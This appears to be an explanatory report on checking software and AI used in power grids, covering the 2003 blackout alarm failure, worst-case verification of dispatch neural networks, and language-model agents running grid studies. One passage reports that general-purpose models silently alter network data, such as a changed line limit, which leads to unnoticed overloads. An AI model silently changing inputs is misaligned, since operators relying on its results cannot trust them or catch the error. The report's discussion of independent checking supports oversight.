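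Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The operators received no alarms and assumed nothing was wrong. A neighbouring utility had earlier reported a brief shutdown of one of these lines at 14:32, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report because it did not match the information in the control room.

As with Ariane 5, the backup did not help because it inherited the fault. When an alarm program reports only problems, operators cannot tell from its silence whether nothing is wrong or the program has failed. FirstEnergy's system had no separate alarm for the program's failure. The restart showed that checking whether the program is running would not be enough. A better monitor would regularly send the program a test event and confirm that an alarm appears.

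The Register (2004) noted that the official report lists the silent alarm failure among the direct causes. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, instead argued in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes were the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not events such as the failure of the alarm processor.

### Neural networks that predict dispatch

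A neural network trained on past solutions can predict a dispatch far faster than a solver can compute it. Developers usually test such a network on sample demands. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) instead calculated the worst constraint violation the network could produce for any demand in a given range.

Each artificial neuron in their networks outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. One yes-or-no variable per neuron can describe this choice exactly, which turns the search for the worst demand into an integer program. The researchers let each customer's demand vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum and solved the program to optimality. The table gives averages over five trained networks for each grid.

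| Buses | Worst line overload in 100,000 samples (MW) | Worst overload for any allowed demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The true worst case for the 118-bus grid was 33 times as bad as estimated from the samples. For the 57-bus grid, the result proves that no allowed demand causes an overload. These guarantees assume a fixed set of lines, so they no longer hold after a line fails.

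The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of demands, so it helps to use a network on a narrower range than it was trained on. In three grids, narrowing the range by 8 percentage points at each end cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, reduced the worst violations by including the physical equations in training.

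In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) moved to the AC equations and grids of up to 793 buses. They trained networks to reduce a provable upper bound on constraint violations. On the largest grid, this lowered the bound on voltage violations from a physically meaningless 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times.

A bound of 0.35 still allows a voltage far outside its limits. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues computed a bound for each operating constraint, which they describe as verifying all of them. The smallest grid, with 57 buses, is the only one for which they proved that no line exceeds its limit.

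Checking each prediction avoids the need to prove anything about the neural network that made it. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a method in which one network predicts a DC dispatch and a second predicts the dual multipliers. Simple formulas then adjust both predictions so that they satisfy their constraints. The adjusted multipliers give a lower bound on the minimum cost, and the dispatch's cost can exceed the minimum by no more than it exceeds this bound. If that difference is too large, an ordinary solver computes the dispatch instead.

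Klamkin and colleagues tested this on 240,000 dispatch problems for a European grid model with 9,241 buses. With networks trained for a tolerance of 1%, the speed-up over the solver alone depended on the tolerance the user chose:

| Largest allowed distance from the optimum | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64 times |
| 1% | 925 times |
| 2% | 1,113 times |

A poor prediction adds time but does not lower the quality of the accepted answer. *Optimization Learning* (2025) reports that predicted multipliers can give tight bounds, with average gaps of 0.25% to 0.5% on large DC problems. However, Klamkin and colleagues' certificate concerns cost in a model that allows line overloads at a high penalty. A certified dispatch could still contain a small overload, so a user should also check the line limits directly, which only requires substituting the dispatch into the constraints.

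The checker's own formulas need checking too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a network that predicts AC dispatches. The competition's file format does not support trigonometric functions, so the organisers built the violation calculation into the network. If that calculation contained a mistake, a verifier could correctly prove a statement about the wrong limits.

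### Language models that run grid studies

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as support for operators, who still make the decisions. Research on language models has been similarly cautious. In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), agents set up and run established engineering programs instead of doing the calculations themselves.

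This removes arithmetic mistakes by the model but leaves errors in the input. *PFAgent* (2026) cites evidence that general-purpose models silently change the description of the network, even in simple tasks. If an agent enters a limit of 100 MW instead of 80 for the line from bus 1 to bus 3, the solver will return the $3,000 dispatch in the first row of the earlier table, which is correct for the limit it was given. A checker that reads the agent's file will accept this dispatch, but one that reads the original data will find the overload.

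The evaluator in the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses the safer design. It recomputes the physical quantities from the original case, checks them against the limits and lists any violations. The score does not depend on the agent's explanation, so a fluent but wrong argument cannot raise it.

A single calculation can't confirm the answers to some tasks. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) asks agents to find pairs of failures that would overload a grid with 39 buses, and limits how many cases they can simulate. A simulation can confirm that a pair is dangerous, but not that the agent found every dangerous pair. The grid's 46 lines form 1,035 pairs, and a computer can easily test them all, but the European model that Klamkin and colleagues used has 16,049 lines, which form about 129 million pairs.

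Reported error rates can overstate reliability. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), agents with four different language models completed 120 sessions, and every result matched a human-designed simulation within tolerance. Even if the sessions were independent, 120 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%. The sessions also repeated a relatively simple task, so they provide little evidence about harder ones. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* notes that studies exaggerate reliability if they report only successful runs. It recommends keeping the input data, tool versions and exact commands so that others can repeat the work.

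### Rules for tools and operators

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic safety systems. It divides offline software tools into three classes:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running program.
- T2 tools, such as test programs and static analysers, can miss an error but cannot introduce one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the running program and can introduce an error.

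For T2 and T3 tools, engineers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail. For T3 tools, they also need either evidence that the tool meets its specification or, failing that, measures to control the effects of its errors. A language model that writes control code would fall into T3. Nobody has a complete specification for such a model, so its users would have to control the effects of its errors, for instance by checking every program it writes.

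A proof can support the qualification of a T3 tool, as it does for the control software of emergency generators at nuclear plants. If the grid fails, diesel engines must supply power to control and cool the reactor. AbsInt's *User story* describes MTU Friedrichshafen engines that deliver up to 7 MW and have a digital control unit that performs only safety functions. The unit must keep the engine either stopped or running at the requested speed. Its software combines handwritten C code with C code from a model-based generator, and CompCert compiles both.

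AbsInt, which sells CompCert, and MTU used the compiler's correctness proof as part of the evidence to qualify it. The proof doesn't cover the assembler and linker, so a separate program checks them by comparing their output with the code that CompCert produced. MTU's *Power Generation* states that the company's engine controller for nuclear plants complies with IEC 60880, the standard for software with the most important safety functions in such plants, but the compiler's proof supports only one part of that claim.

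NERC has so far said more about the uses of AI than about how to qualify it. Its non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations discusses the rapid growth of new products and the increasing complexity of the grid, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the US Department of Energy, also non-binding, focus on the potential benefits for reliability.

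NERC's reliability standards bind grid operators whether or not their tools use AI. The task force on the 2003 blackout called for mandatory rules with substantial penalties, and US operators have had to follow such rules since 2007. One standard requires transmission operators to make sure someone assesses their grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. Another, in force since 2018, requires a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails.
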